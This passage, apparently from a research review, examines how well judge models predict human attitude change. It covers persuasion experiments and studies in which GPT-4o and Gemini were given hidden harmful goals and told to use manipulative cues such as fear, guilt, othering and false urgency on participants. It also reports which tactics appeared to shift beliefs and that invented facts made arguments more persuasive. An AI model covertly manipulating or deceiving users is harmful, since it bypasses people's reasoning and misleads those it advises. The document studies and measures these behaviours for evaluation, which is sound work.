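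Readers' starting positions also make the scores noisier. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of Anthropic's participants who began at the strongest level of agreement, and so could not move up, stayed there. An argument that raised support by one point in every reader who began below the top would score 1 if none of its three readers began at the top, but 0.67 if one did. Among participants who began at the strongest level of disagreement, 74.4% also did not move, although they had room to move up.

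Comparing each author's average score, rather than the scores of single arguments, would remove most of the noise. Each model's average comes from 672 readings (56 claims, four prompts and three readers), so under the same assumptions it would typically be wrong by only about 0.04 points. But the study had only six averages to compare, one for each of the five models and one for the human writers. With six averages, a correlation whose true value is zero has a standard error of about 0.45, so almost any result could be due to chance. Anthropic did not report whether it correlated the scores of single arguments or the averages.

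### Later attempts to score the same arguments

Anthropic released the claims, the arguments and the participants' ratings so other researchers could run their own tests. Gong and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each argument was persuasive. Their short prompt gave no criteria and allowed only a yes or no answer. They excluded participants whose initial support for a claim was at either end of the scale, and counted an argument as persuasive for a participant if that person's support rose by more than one point.

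GPT-4o rated 98.4% of the arguments that had persuaded their reader as persuasive, but only 32.6% of all the arguments it rated persuasive had done so. With its accuracy of 32.8%, these figures imply that about 33% of the readings in the test set counted as persuasive and that GPT-4o rated about 99% of all readings persuasive. A program that rated every argument persuasive would have done just as well, with an F1 score (a common measure that combines the first two percentages) of 0.494, compared with 0.490 for GPT-4o.

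The same model did much better when Gong and colleagues tested it on pairs of arguments from debate websites. It chose the argument that a crowd had found more convincing 85.5% of the time. The two tasks also differed in format, so these results may not show that judge models can predict persuasiveness ratings but not attitude change. A judge choosing between two arguments cannot call both persuasive. GPT-4o might have ranked Anthropic's arguments better if the prompt had asked for a score instead of a yes or no.

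The attitude measure was also harder to predict because each label came from a single reader. If one reader's support rose by two points and the other two readers of the same argument did not move, the argument would count as persuasive once and unpersuasive twice, and a judge that saw only the text could not be right about all three. A program that Gong and colleagues trained on this data, using 55 features of the wording, did little better than GPT-4o. Of the arguments it picked as persuasive, 35.9% had persuaded their reader, barely above the 33% expected from picking at random. Its features were mostly word lists and simple patterns, so a program that better captured meaning might have predicted persuasion more accurately.

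In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 and Google's smaller Gemma 3 12B the claim, the argument and the reader's initial rating, and asked them to predict the reader's rating afterwards. The models consistently predicted a rise, however weak the argument. The researchers corrected this by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that ratings could also fall. They compared both models with a small neural network that combined the initial rating with a language model's scores for six rhetorical strategies. They had trained this network on 2,757 of the readings.

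| Predictor | Typical error (points) | R² | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, original prompt | 2.09 | −0.23 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B, revised prompt | 1.89 | −0.01 | 20% |
| o3, original prompt | 1.00 | 0.72 | 37% |
| o3, revised prompt | 0.99 | 0.72 | 38% |
| Trained network | 0.82 | 0.81 | 46% |

R² is the share of the variation in final ratings that the predictions account for. Guessing the average final rating for everyone gives an R² of 0, so Gemma's predictions were slightly worse than that guess, even though it had each reader's initial rating.

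o3's R² of 0.72 may owe little to the arguments it was given. Most people's final ratings are close to their initial ones, so a rule that ignored the argument and repeated the initial rating could also have a high R². Labruna and colleagues did not report how well such a rule would do. Their figures imply that the final ratings had a variance of about 3.5, so the rule would match o3's R² if the squared changes in rating averaged about 1. That would happen if, for example, half of the readers kept their initial rating, a third moved by one point and a sixth moved by two. The rule would then predict the exact final rating for 50% of readers, compared with 38% for o3.

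The same doubt applies to the trained network, which may have done better than o3 by learning how much readers' attitudes typically change from each starting point. Labruna and colleagues did not test the network without the strategy scores, so they could not rule this out.

The models' training data may also have included this dataset. Anthropic linked to it in a post of April 2024, before the training data ended (June 2024 for o3 and August 2024 for Gemma). Labruna and colleagues ruled out this overlap because they dated the dataset's release to September 2024. Any answers the models had memorised would have made their predictions look better than they were.

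Gong and colleagues tested yes-or-no verdicts, and Labruna and colleagues tested predictions of individual readers' final positions. Neither study reported the correlation between a judge's scores for the arguments and the average attitude change those arguments produced, so neither filled the gap that Anthropic left. The released data would be enough to calculate that correlation and its noise ceiling, because the disagreement among each argument's three readers can be used to estimate how noisy their average is.

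### Model size and basic competence

There is more evidence on political messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) presents the final version of a 2024 experiment with 25,982 Americans. The researchers tested 24 language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the most capable at the time. The other 22 had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained these 22 on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions so that differences in this stage of training would not distort the comparison.

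Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring people to work to receive Medicaid. About three quarters of the participants read one of these 720 messages, 5% read a message by a human writer and 20% read nothing. All participants then answered four questions about the position on a scale from 0 to 100.

Larger models changed attitudes more, but with sharply diminishing returns. A tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 percentage points, whether from 700 million to 7 billion parameters or from 7 billion to 70 billion. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

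To find out why larger models were more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, reading level, and shares of moral and emotional words. They also scored each message from 0 to 3 for task completion, with one point each for mostly correct spelling and grammar, staying on the topic, and arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the individual points. GPT-4 agreed with the final human scores 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score every message.

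Task completion was the only one of these measures that significantly predicted attitude change. The researchers estimated that models averaging 2 or less on task completion were not persuasive at all, and that persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. When they adjusted for task completion, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Larger models may have been more persuasive mostly because they more reliably wrote a readable message for the assigned side.

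In the 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, but in the published version they wrote only that better coherence and consistency "may mediate" it. They did not assign task-completion scores at random, so something they did not measure that also improves with size could be responsible. They also ran this analysis after seeing the data, without registering it in advance.

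GPT-4 was in effect a judge model in this study, and its task-completion scores predicted attitude change. The scores were based on three simple questions that have almost nothing to do with eloquence. But they were useful only because some of the models wrote badly. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both had perfect scores, so their scores could not show which of them was more persuasive, or which of their messages would work best. As with the debate speeches, a judge's persuasiveness ratings could correlate well with attitude change across all 24 models just by giving the worst writing low scores.

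Messages of similar basic quality may still differ greatly in their effects. The standard deviation across messages was 3.42 points, which is large compared with the average effect of 5.77, whereas models of the same size differed from one another by only about 1 point. Some of the variation between messages must come from the smaller models' failures. An evaluator would want a judge's ratings to account for the rest, since measures such as length and emotional vocabulary did not explain it.

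The published messages, especially the 120 by the four largest models, could be used for a better test of judge models. Because of how the researchers assigned participants, each of those 120 messages had about 81 readers, while each message by the 14 smallest models had about 12. If people's opinions had a standard deviation of 30 points and the true effects varied equally in both groups, a perfect judge's ratings could reach a correlation with measured attitude change of about 0.72 for the largest models' messages and 0.37 for the smallest models' messages. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 how persuasive the messages were.

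### Which qualities of a text matter

More recent models differ in persuasiveness, although the 2024 experiment might suggest that all models that write competently are about equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The Claude models were consistently the most persuasive and Grok 4 was the least, and this held across most of the political issues. All seven can write a clear message on an assigned topic, so basic competence is unlikely to explain the differences, and a judge would have to recognise some other quality to rank the models correctly.

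Evidence about what that quality might be is limited. Anthropic found that rhetorical and emotional language worked less well than logical reasoning and evidence. This fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that the share of emotional words did not predict attitude change. Neither result supports a rubric that awards points for vivid or moving language, at least for short arguments about policy.

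Signs of logical structure may also mislead a judge. In the debate-website pairs that Gong and colleagues analysed, the strongest predictor of which argument a crowd found more convincing was a group of features that included words such as "because" and "therefore". In Anthropic's data, the same group had no detectable relation to attitude change, while language that signals expertise and credibility had the clearest positive relation. These results are tentative because Gong and colleagues' program predicted attitude change poorly overall. If they hold, a judge trained on people's ratings would reward arguments for looking well organised, even when this did not help them change minds.

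False evidence can also persuade people. Of the four prompts, the one that let Claude models invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments, and Anthropic suggested that readers may not always check what they are told. A judge that recognised the inventions and marked them down would assess argument quality better, but it would underestimate how much those arguments changed people's attitudes.

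## Experiments with conversations

In a conversation, a persuader can answer objections and adapt its arguments to the other person. The transcript that a judge model scores also includes that person's replies, which may show agreement or doubt. But no two people have the same conversation, so researchers cannot reduce noise by averaging several people's attitude changes, as they can with a written message. Two teams published studies in 2026 in which people reported their beliefs before and after talking with a chatbot, and judge models scored the conversations.

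### Advice from an assistant with a hidden goal

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), an MIT-led study, recruited 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

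The researchers randomly assigned participants to six versions of the assistant. Two had a hidden harmful goal, such as making the user dependent on the assistant, and two had a hidden prosocial goal, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. The other two had no hidden goal and were told to give balanced pros and cons. One version of each kind also received a profile of the participant, including their personality and values.

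On each turn, the versions with a goal received three manipulative tactics drawn at random. One played on emotions such as fear or guilt, one used social pressure such as an appeal to authority, and one exploited habits of attention, for example by suggesting an offer was scarce. GPT-4o could use one of them or none.

Participants' beliefs changed by 15.7 points on average, counting rises and falls alike. These mostly cancelled out, and the published effect size implies an average net change of about 3 points. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high for participants whose assistant had a harmful goal as for other participants. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 115 people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the assistant, beliefs changed by almost the same amount, 15.8 points.

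### What existing judge prompts predicted

Shen and colleagues then ran judge prompts from earlier research on all 1,035 transcripts, again using GPT-4o. One prompt from the PersuSafety benchmark is for rating overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and another is for detecting unethical persuasion strategies. The rest are for rating ethical qualities or detecting deception (AI-LieDar), manipulation in court (CLAIM) or mental manipulation (MentalManip, whose examples come from film dialogue).

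| What the judge looked for | Scale | Correlation with size of belief change |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness (PersuSafety) | 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| Any unethical strategy (PersuSafety) | Yes or no | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness, authenticity and fairness, averaged | 1 to 5 | −0.021 |
| Deception (AI-LieDar) | Three levels | 0.007 |
| Manipulation in court (CLAIM) | Yes or no | 0.039 |
| Mental manipulation (MentalManip) | Yes or no | −0.022 |

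The yes-or-no rows give r, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, and the other rows give ρ. Only the persuasiveness rating had a statistically significant correlation (ρ = 0.137). Squaring that correlation shows that the ratings accounted for about 1.9% of the variation in how the conversations ranked by size of belief change. If two conversations were picked at random, the one with the higher rating would have the larger change roughly 55% of the time.

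The sample was large enough to make these figures fairly precise. The true correlation for the persuasiveness rating is probably between 0.08 and 0.20, and none of the detectors is likely to have a true correlation much above 0.1 or much below −0.1.

The size of a belief change is an imperfect test of a persuasiveness rating because it ignores direction. Someone who moves 20 points away from the position the assistant was promoting counts the same as someone who moves 20 points toward it. Careless use of the slider also adds to the measured change.

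Shen and colleagues also correlated the persuasiveness rating with the signed change, which is positive when belief in the statement rises. The correlation was 0.095, which accounts for about 0.9% of the variation. But this measure has a different problem, because its sign depends on which side the assistant argues. Suppose one assistant recommends risky investments and raises a participant's belief in the investing statement from 40 to 60, while another recommends caution and lowers a participant's belief from 60 to 40. The two assistants were equally persuasive and should get the same rating, but their signed changes are +20 and −20.

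A better test would correlate the ratings with attitude change towards the assistant's own goal, in the four versions that had one. Shen and colleagues did not report that correlation, which could be higher than 0.137.

Noise may also have weakened the correlation, since each conversation had only one participant. But the transcripts contained more information than the rating used, because when GPT-4o was given participants' initial beliefs and asked to predict their final ones, the predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.46.

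### GPT-4o as judge of its own conversations

GPT-4o both conducted the conversations and judged them. A bias towards its own writing may not have changed the correlation much, because GPT-4o wrote the assistant's side of every transcript, so the bias could have raised all the ratings by a similar amount. But GPT-4o might have failed to detect persuasive techniques that it often uses. Using a judge from another company as well would have shown how much this mattered, although Shen and colleagues used only GPT-4o for these prompts.

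Using a single persuader probably lowered the correlation too, because a judge had to distinguish between conversations that were all by the same competent writer. In the political-message experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a judge could do fairly well just by giving low scores to the models that wrote badly.

The participants' replies could have had the opposite effect. If someone wrote that the assistant had changed their mind, GPT-4o could have rated that conversation highly because of the reply rather than the assistant's arguments. Part of the 0.137 might therefore come from participants' reactions. Ratings based only on the assistant's messages would show how much, but the published analysis gave GPT-4o the full conversations.

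The detectors' results may be near zero because manipulative tactics make little difference to how much people change their beliefs, or because GPT-4o failed to detect the tactics. Several of the detectors came from settings very different from everyday advice, and Shen and colleagues did not report how accurate each one was on these transcripts.

A separate check suggests that detection was at least part of the problem. Two trained people and a judge model rated a small sample of conversations from 1 to 5 on how far the assistant pursued a hidden goal. The two people agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80). They gave the versions with a goal an average of 4.54, while the judge gave them only 2.17. The judge rated these versions above the neutral ones, which it gave an average of 1.17, but it missed much of the steering that the two people saw.

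### A judge that counts manipulative cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested its detector more thoroughly. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the public policy experiments, participants gave their opinion of a policy. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious food supplements.

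About two thirds of the participants then had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. Under explicit steering, the model had instructions to use particular manipulative cues. Without explicit steering, it had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The remaining participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

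A judge model checked each of Gemini's responses in the public policy conversations for eight cues:

| Cue | What counts |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating real dangers or making up new ones |
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel they have acted wrongly, or would by doing nothing |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group bad qualities or unfairly blaming it |
| Doubt in environment | Undermining trust in the people or institutions around someone |
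| Doubt in perception | Making someone question their own memory, abilities or view of events |
| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a group |
| False urgency or scarcity | Hurrying a decision by stressing limited time or supply |

Some of these definitions can't be applied from writing style alone. For example, a warning that facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests is an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates the danger, so classifying it requires knowing roughly how large the danger is. The judge's prompt included labelled examples to help it apply the definitions.

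Akbulut and colleagues tested the judge on two sets of responses. On clear examples labelled by two to five professors, its accuracy was 94.8%. It found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of the cues it reported were real. They also built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which two people then labelled. On this set, the judge's accuracy was 57.3%, and 69.9% of the cues it reported matched the human labels.

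The judge's accuracy on ordinary conversations is probably between those two figures, because the easy set left out borderline responses and the hard set left out obviously innocent ones. Experts also labelled a few of the hard responses, and they agreed more with the judge (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15) than with laypeople (−0.046). An alpha of 0.15 is barely above chance, so this is weak support for the judge, although Akbulut and colleagues count it in the judge's favour. The hard cases may have no settled answer for a judge to match.

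The judge seems to have raised few false alarms about ordinary advice. In conversations with simulated participants where the model's only task was to help them reach a decision, the judge flagged 1.9% of the model's responses.

Tests with simulated participants overestimated how often the model would manipulate real people. With explicit steering, the judge flagged 64.5% of responses to simulated participants and 30.3% of responses to real ones. Without it, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave in conversation.

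### Three times as many cues, but similar outcomes

Explicit steering made the judge flag more than three times as many responses to real participants. If the flagged cues made the model persuasive, explicit steering should also have changed many more participants' minds.

The researchers measured attitude change in two ways, depending on where a participant started. If a participant was neutral or already leaned towards the model's position, their belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. If a participant leaned the other way, their belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint. The percentages below come from the published counts.

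| Domain and outcome | Explicit steering | No explicit steering | Cards | Significant difference between AI conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | No |
| Public policy, flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% | No |
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | Yes |
| Finance, flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% | No |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | Yes |
| Health, flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% | Yes |

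On public policy, both kinds of conversation changed more minds than the cards did. The two kinds of conversation did not differ significantly from each other, though there may still have been a small difference. The gap in flipped beliefs was between 3 and 4 percentage points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 10 points.

Participants could also act on their views, for example by signing a petition, donating part of their bonus or investing it. None of these actions differed significantly between the two AI conditions. However, explicit steering had an at least slightly larger effect on all twelve belief and action outcomes across the three domains. This suggests that explicit steering had a small benefit, although the twelve results are not independent, because the same people contributed to several of them.

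Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues only in public policy, where they had tested the judge, so nobody knows how much explicit steering increased the cues in the other domains. The significant differences in finance and health therefore do not show that manipulative cues worked there.

In health, participants may have found the model more competent under explicit steering. They rated it 3.32 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 2.78 without explicit steering, while the ratings for public policy were almost the same (4.36 with explicit steering and 4.32 without). The researchers suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging. If the explicit instructions partly overcame those safeguards, the model could have become more persuasive for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

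The rule against inventing misinformation may also explain the differences. If Gemini made more false claims under explicit steering, those claims could have persuaded people even when they contained none of the eight cues. Arguments written by Anthropic's models had been most persuasive when the models could invent facts.

### Whether particular cues change minds

Some cues might persuade people while others put them off, and an overall count would not show the difference. Akbulut and colleagues therefore correlated the presence of each common cue in a conversation with the outcomes. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change the participant's belief. Conversations with othering and maligning, or with doubt about the participant's environment, were more likely to change it. No cue correlated significantly with what participants did afterwards.

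Some of these results could be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct the significance levels for the number of correlations they tested. Eight cues and four outcomes would give 32 tests, and one or two would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no cue had any effect. The analysis left out rare cues, so there were probably fewer than 32 tests.

A correlation between fear appeals and attitude change may not be causal, even if it is not due to chance. Gemini chose its words in response to what each person wrote, and may have used fear more often on people who were already resisting. Suppose that a persuader talks to 100 open-minded people and 100 resistant ones, and that 60% of the open-minded people and 20% of the resistant people change sides whatever it says. The persuader uses fear on 20 of the open-minded people and, because the resistant people keep objecting, on 60 of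 the resistant ones. On average, 30% of the people who heard fear appeals would change sides, compared with about 47% of the others, even though the appeals had no effect.

| | With fear appeals | Without fear appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded people | 12 of 20 change sides | 48 of 80 change sides |
| Resistant people | 12 of 60 change sides | 8 of 40 change sides |
| Everyone | 24 of 80 (30%) | 56 of 120 (47%) |

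Fear appears to make people less likely to change sides, although it makes no difference within each group. The same problem could make a useless cue look effective. For example, if a participant who was already easy to persuade said they distrusted the government and Gemini agreed, the judge might record doubt about the participant's environment as a cue.

Conversation length could also matter, because participants could continue past the minimum of five exchanges and a longer conversation gives the model more chances to use a cue. If people who disagreed tended to argue for longer, a higher number of cues would be associated with failure to persuade.

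Fear appeals could also backfire if people notice the pressure and resent it. In the public policy conversations, participants rated Gemini slightly less balanced under explicit steering (3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.70 without it), so some probably noticed a difference. Writing for Google DeepMind, King (2026) suggests in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that some tactics may be more likely than others to lead to harm, but adds that understanding how they work will take further research.

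The comparison between explicit and non-explicit steering is better causal evidence than the correlations, because each participant's model was randomly assigned its instructions. But the instructions changed the whole mix of cues. Othering could have increased persuasion while fear appeals reduced it, and the comparison would show only the small net effect.

Researchers could use the MIT-led study's data to test individual tactics. GPT-4o chose which tactic to use, but only from three drawn at random each turn, so by chance some assistants had more opportunities to use fear than others. Researchers could compare participants by how often fear was among the options in the first five turns, which everyone completed. A participant's resistance could not have affected that number. Shen and colleagues did not report this comparison.

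### Detecting a tactic and predicting its effect

A judge can detect a tactic accurately even if the tactic doesn't affect whether people change their minds. For example, researchers can use expert labels to check whether a judge correctly identifies appeals to guilt in a response, but those labels don't show whether the appeals work on people.

As with the chain through human ratings, a detector's correlation with attitude change can be roughly estimated by multiplying its correlation with the tactic by the tactic's correlation with attitude change. An excellent detector of a nearly useless tactic might have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, while a poor detector of a fairly effective tactic might have one of 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. Improving the poor detector could raise its estimate to as much as 0.4, but even a perfect detector of the nearly useless tactic would reach only 0.05.

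Shen and colleagues conclude that existing judges are "linguistic classifiers" and not "behavioral predictors". Their results show that the detectors' verdicts did not predict belief change, but not that the detectors classified the conversations correctly. In the DeepMind study, the judge performed well on clear examples and detected many more cues under explicit steering. The similar outcomes in public policy are therefore stronger evidence that tactics may be a poor predictor of attitude change even when a judge detects them correctly.

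Most detectors also don't record the direction of persuasion. They would label an assistant manipulative whether it used guilt to encourage saving or to encourage risky investing. In the MIT-led study, the assistant's goal affected the direction of belief change, so a label that ignored the goal could not predict whether a belief would rise or fall.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation is wrong even when it fails, because it tries to bypass a person's ability to reason. On that view, counting cues is still useful for measuring how often a model tries to manipulate people, provided the detector is accurate. They also considered whether developers could estimate a model's effect on people before release by counting its cues. Cues did not predict outcomes strongly enough for this, and Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately. According to King, Google DeepMind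 uses these evaluations as the basis for testing its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for harmful manipulation.

Detecting tactics may also help protect people during a conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden goal. Some of them used an interface that named the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives as they talked. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's goal than those of people who saw no disclosures.

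This does not show that the tactics caused the belief change, because the interface also revealed the hidden incentives. People who learn that an adviser has a concealed motive may discount the advice even if the labels on its tactics are wrong. In an earlier round of 12 interviews, the model manipulated people so openly that they often noticed without help, and the disclosures added little. Smith and colleagues made the model subtler for the main experiment, so the 78% reduction applies to manipulation that people were less likely to recognise by themselves.

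## Opinion changes reported on a discussion forum

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. Moderators require posters to accept that they may be wrong, explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters, and respond promptly to challengers. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (Δ) and explains how and why their view changed.

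In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, a total of 20,626 posts and 1,260,266 comments, and released them for other researchers. Dönmez and Falenska (2025) point out in *I understand your perspective* that the collection predates 2016, so no language model wrote any of it.

People on ChangeMyView post opinions they already hold and report a change of mind without a researcher asking. In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose the topic, pay people to read about it and then ask for their opinion. Several challengers usually reply to the same ChangeMyView post, so researchers can compare replies that did and didn't earn a delta from the same reader on the same topic. A delta comes from the person whose opinion was challenged, unlike the debate.org votes that Rescala and colleagues used, which came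 from spectators.

### Eight models in the poster's place

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) compared deltas with the verdicts of eight language models from OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers. The researchers found 2,262 posts whose writers had awarded a delta to a challenger's opening reply without further discussion. They paired each successful reply with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs.

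Each prompt told the model that it was the poster, showed it the post and one reply, and asked whether the reply had changed its view. The model was to answer yes if the original claim no longer fully represented its view, so a substantial adjustment counted as well as a complete reversal. The models were therefore simulating readers rather than rating persuasiveness, but the correct answers came from real people.

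Agreement with the posters was poor, with κ ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. These values are easy to convert into error rates because exactly half of the replies had succeeded. If a model says yes to a share y of the replies, chance alone would make it agree with the posters 0.5y + 0.5(1 − y) of the time, which is 50% whatever y is. The formula for κ then becomes

κ = (1 − error rate − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 − 2 × error rate

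GPT-5.5 was correct on 58.9% of the replies and GPT-4o mini on 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Randomness in the models' answers explains little of this. Chen and colleagues ran the whole test three times, and any two runs of GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on at least 92.8% of the replies. Only MiniMax-M2.5 was much less consistent, at 71%.

### Similar totals from opposite errors

All eight models had error rates between 41.1% and 46.1%, but they made very different kinds of error. The acceptance rates below follow from the published shares of each kind.

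| Model | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 44.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 45.6% |

GLM-4.7 rejected most of the arguments that had changed posters' minds, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted most of those that hadn't. A researcher who used GLM-4.7 in place of human participants might therefore underestimate how readily people change their minds, and one who used Gemini might overestimate it. All eight models accepted fewer replies when prompted to answer as outside observers.

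With equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies, κ equals a model's acceptance rate for successful replies minus its acceptance rate for unsuccessful ones, which is 0.11, 0.13 and 0.09 for these three models. A model's overall acceptance rate therefore doesn't affect κ here, but it would matter a great deal on the forum itself, where few replies succeed. The average discussion has 54 replies, and posters who award any deltas award 1.5 on average. If 3 replies in 100 succeeded, Gemini would accept about 2.5 of the 3 successful replies and 73 of the 97 unsuccessful ones, so only about 3% of the replies it accepted would have changed the poster's mind.

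### Why models agree more with one another

Agreement between pairs of models ranged from a κ of 0.190 (GLM-4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) to 0.548 (GLM-4.7 and the largest Qwen model tested). Even the lowest agreement between models was slightly higher than GPT-5.5's agreement with the posters. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models judge arguments in a similar way to each other but differently from people.

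Noise in the deltas could produce the same pattern, because each delta records only one person's reaction. Models that perfectly estimated how likely a typical poster was to be persuaded would agree with one another completely and still often be wrong about individual posters. Each post has only one author, so there are no other readers' reactions to compare, and the noise ceiling is unknown.

It is probably higher than the eight models reached, though. Tan and colleagues trained a simple program on the overlap in wording between posts and replies, and it picked the successful reply in 65.1% of pairs (κ of about 0.30). They had matched their pairs for similar wording, so the comparison with GPT-5.5's 58.9% is rough, but it suggests that the replies contained useful information that the models missed. Averaging several models' verdicts would not necessarily recover that information, because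 models that agree with one another tend to make the same mistakes.

### Which features went with success

Chen and colleagues fitted two regressions on the same features of the text, one to predict the posters' decisions and the other to predict the models' verdicts. They reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is how many times larger the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) become when a feature increases by one step. For example, the odds ratio of 1.46 for length means that a one-step increase in length would raise a reply's chance of success from 50% to about 59%.

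| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, posters | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

Length was the strongest predictor of both whether a reply persuaded the poster and whether models rated it persuasive. Posters and models differed most clearly on new content, which made a reply more likely to persuade a poster but less likely to be rated persuasive by a model. Tan and colleagues also found that successful replies shared less vocabulary with the post, and that this predicted success better than any other feature. Posters have presumably thought about the points in their own post, so a reply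 that raises a new point may give them more reason to reconsider.

The measure of new content leaves out common words such as "the". It divides the number of distinct remaining words that the post and reply share by the number of distinct remaining words in the two together, then subtracts the result from 1. A post with 100 such words and a reply with 60, of which they share 20, would score 1 − 20/140, or 0.86. Because the measure compares words rather than ideas, a reply that repeated the poster's argument in different words would also score highly.

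The other differences are less convincing. The odds ratios for formatting are almost identical for the models and the posters, although Chen and colleagues conclude that models respond to formatting more than people do. Only the models' result was statistically significant, probably because the models gave eight times as many verdicts as the posters.

The study also reports that long posts reduced the odds of persuasion much more for models (odds ratio 0.83) than for people (0.95). The design doesn't allow a fair comparison, because every post in the sample contributed as many successful replies as unsuccessful ones. The posters' rate of persuasion was therefore fixed at 50% whatever the post's length, while the models could accept more replies to some posts than to others.

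### Emotion and credibility

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label each reply for appeals to reason, to emotion and to credibility, such as the writer's own experience or an expert's authority. Its labels agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

| Appeals in the reply | Posters persuaded | Models persuaded, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 41.7% | 24.3% |
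| Credibility only | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Credibility and emotion | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Reason, credibility and emotion | 57.1% | 65.9% |

The study concludes that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. The figure for emotion comes from only about 60 replies, because only 1% of replies used emotion alone. With so few replies, the posters' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 54%, though even the low end is above the models' average.

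The evidence on credibility is harder to interpret. Replies that combined all three appeals made up 15.2% of the sample, or more than 900 replies, so the gap of almost nine points is unlikely to be due to chance. But those replies also appealed to reason and emotion, and may have been longer than most, so credibility may not be why the models favored them. Posters and models hardly differed on replies that appealed only to credibility, though there were only about a dozen of these.

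Agreement between models and posters was about the same whether the dispute was over a claim of fact, a value judgement or a proposal for action.

### What a delta can miss

A delta records whether a poster reports a change of opinion, but not how large the change is. A poster can award one for a small concession or a complete reversal, and a poster whose confidence drops from 90% to 75% may award none. Posters can also change their minds without saying so, or award a delta only later in the exchange, and Chen and colleagues would then count a persuasive opening reply as a failure.

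Hidden successes of this kind would make models look worse than they are, but probably not by much. If 20% of the replies counted as unsuccessful had really changed the poster's mind, and GPT-5.5 accepted these as often as it accepted the replies that earned deltas, its acceptance rates for persuasive and unpersuasive replies would differ by about 0.22 (0.178 / 0.8) instead of 0.18.

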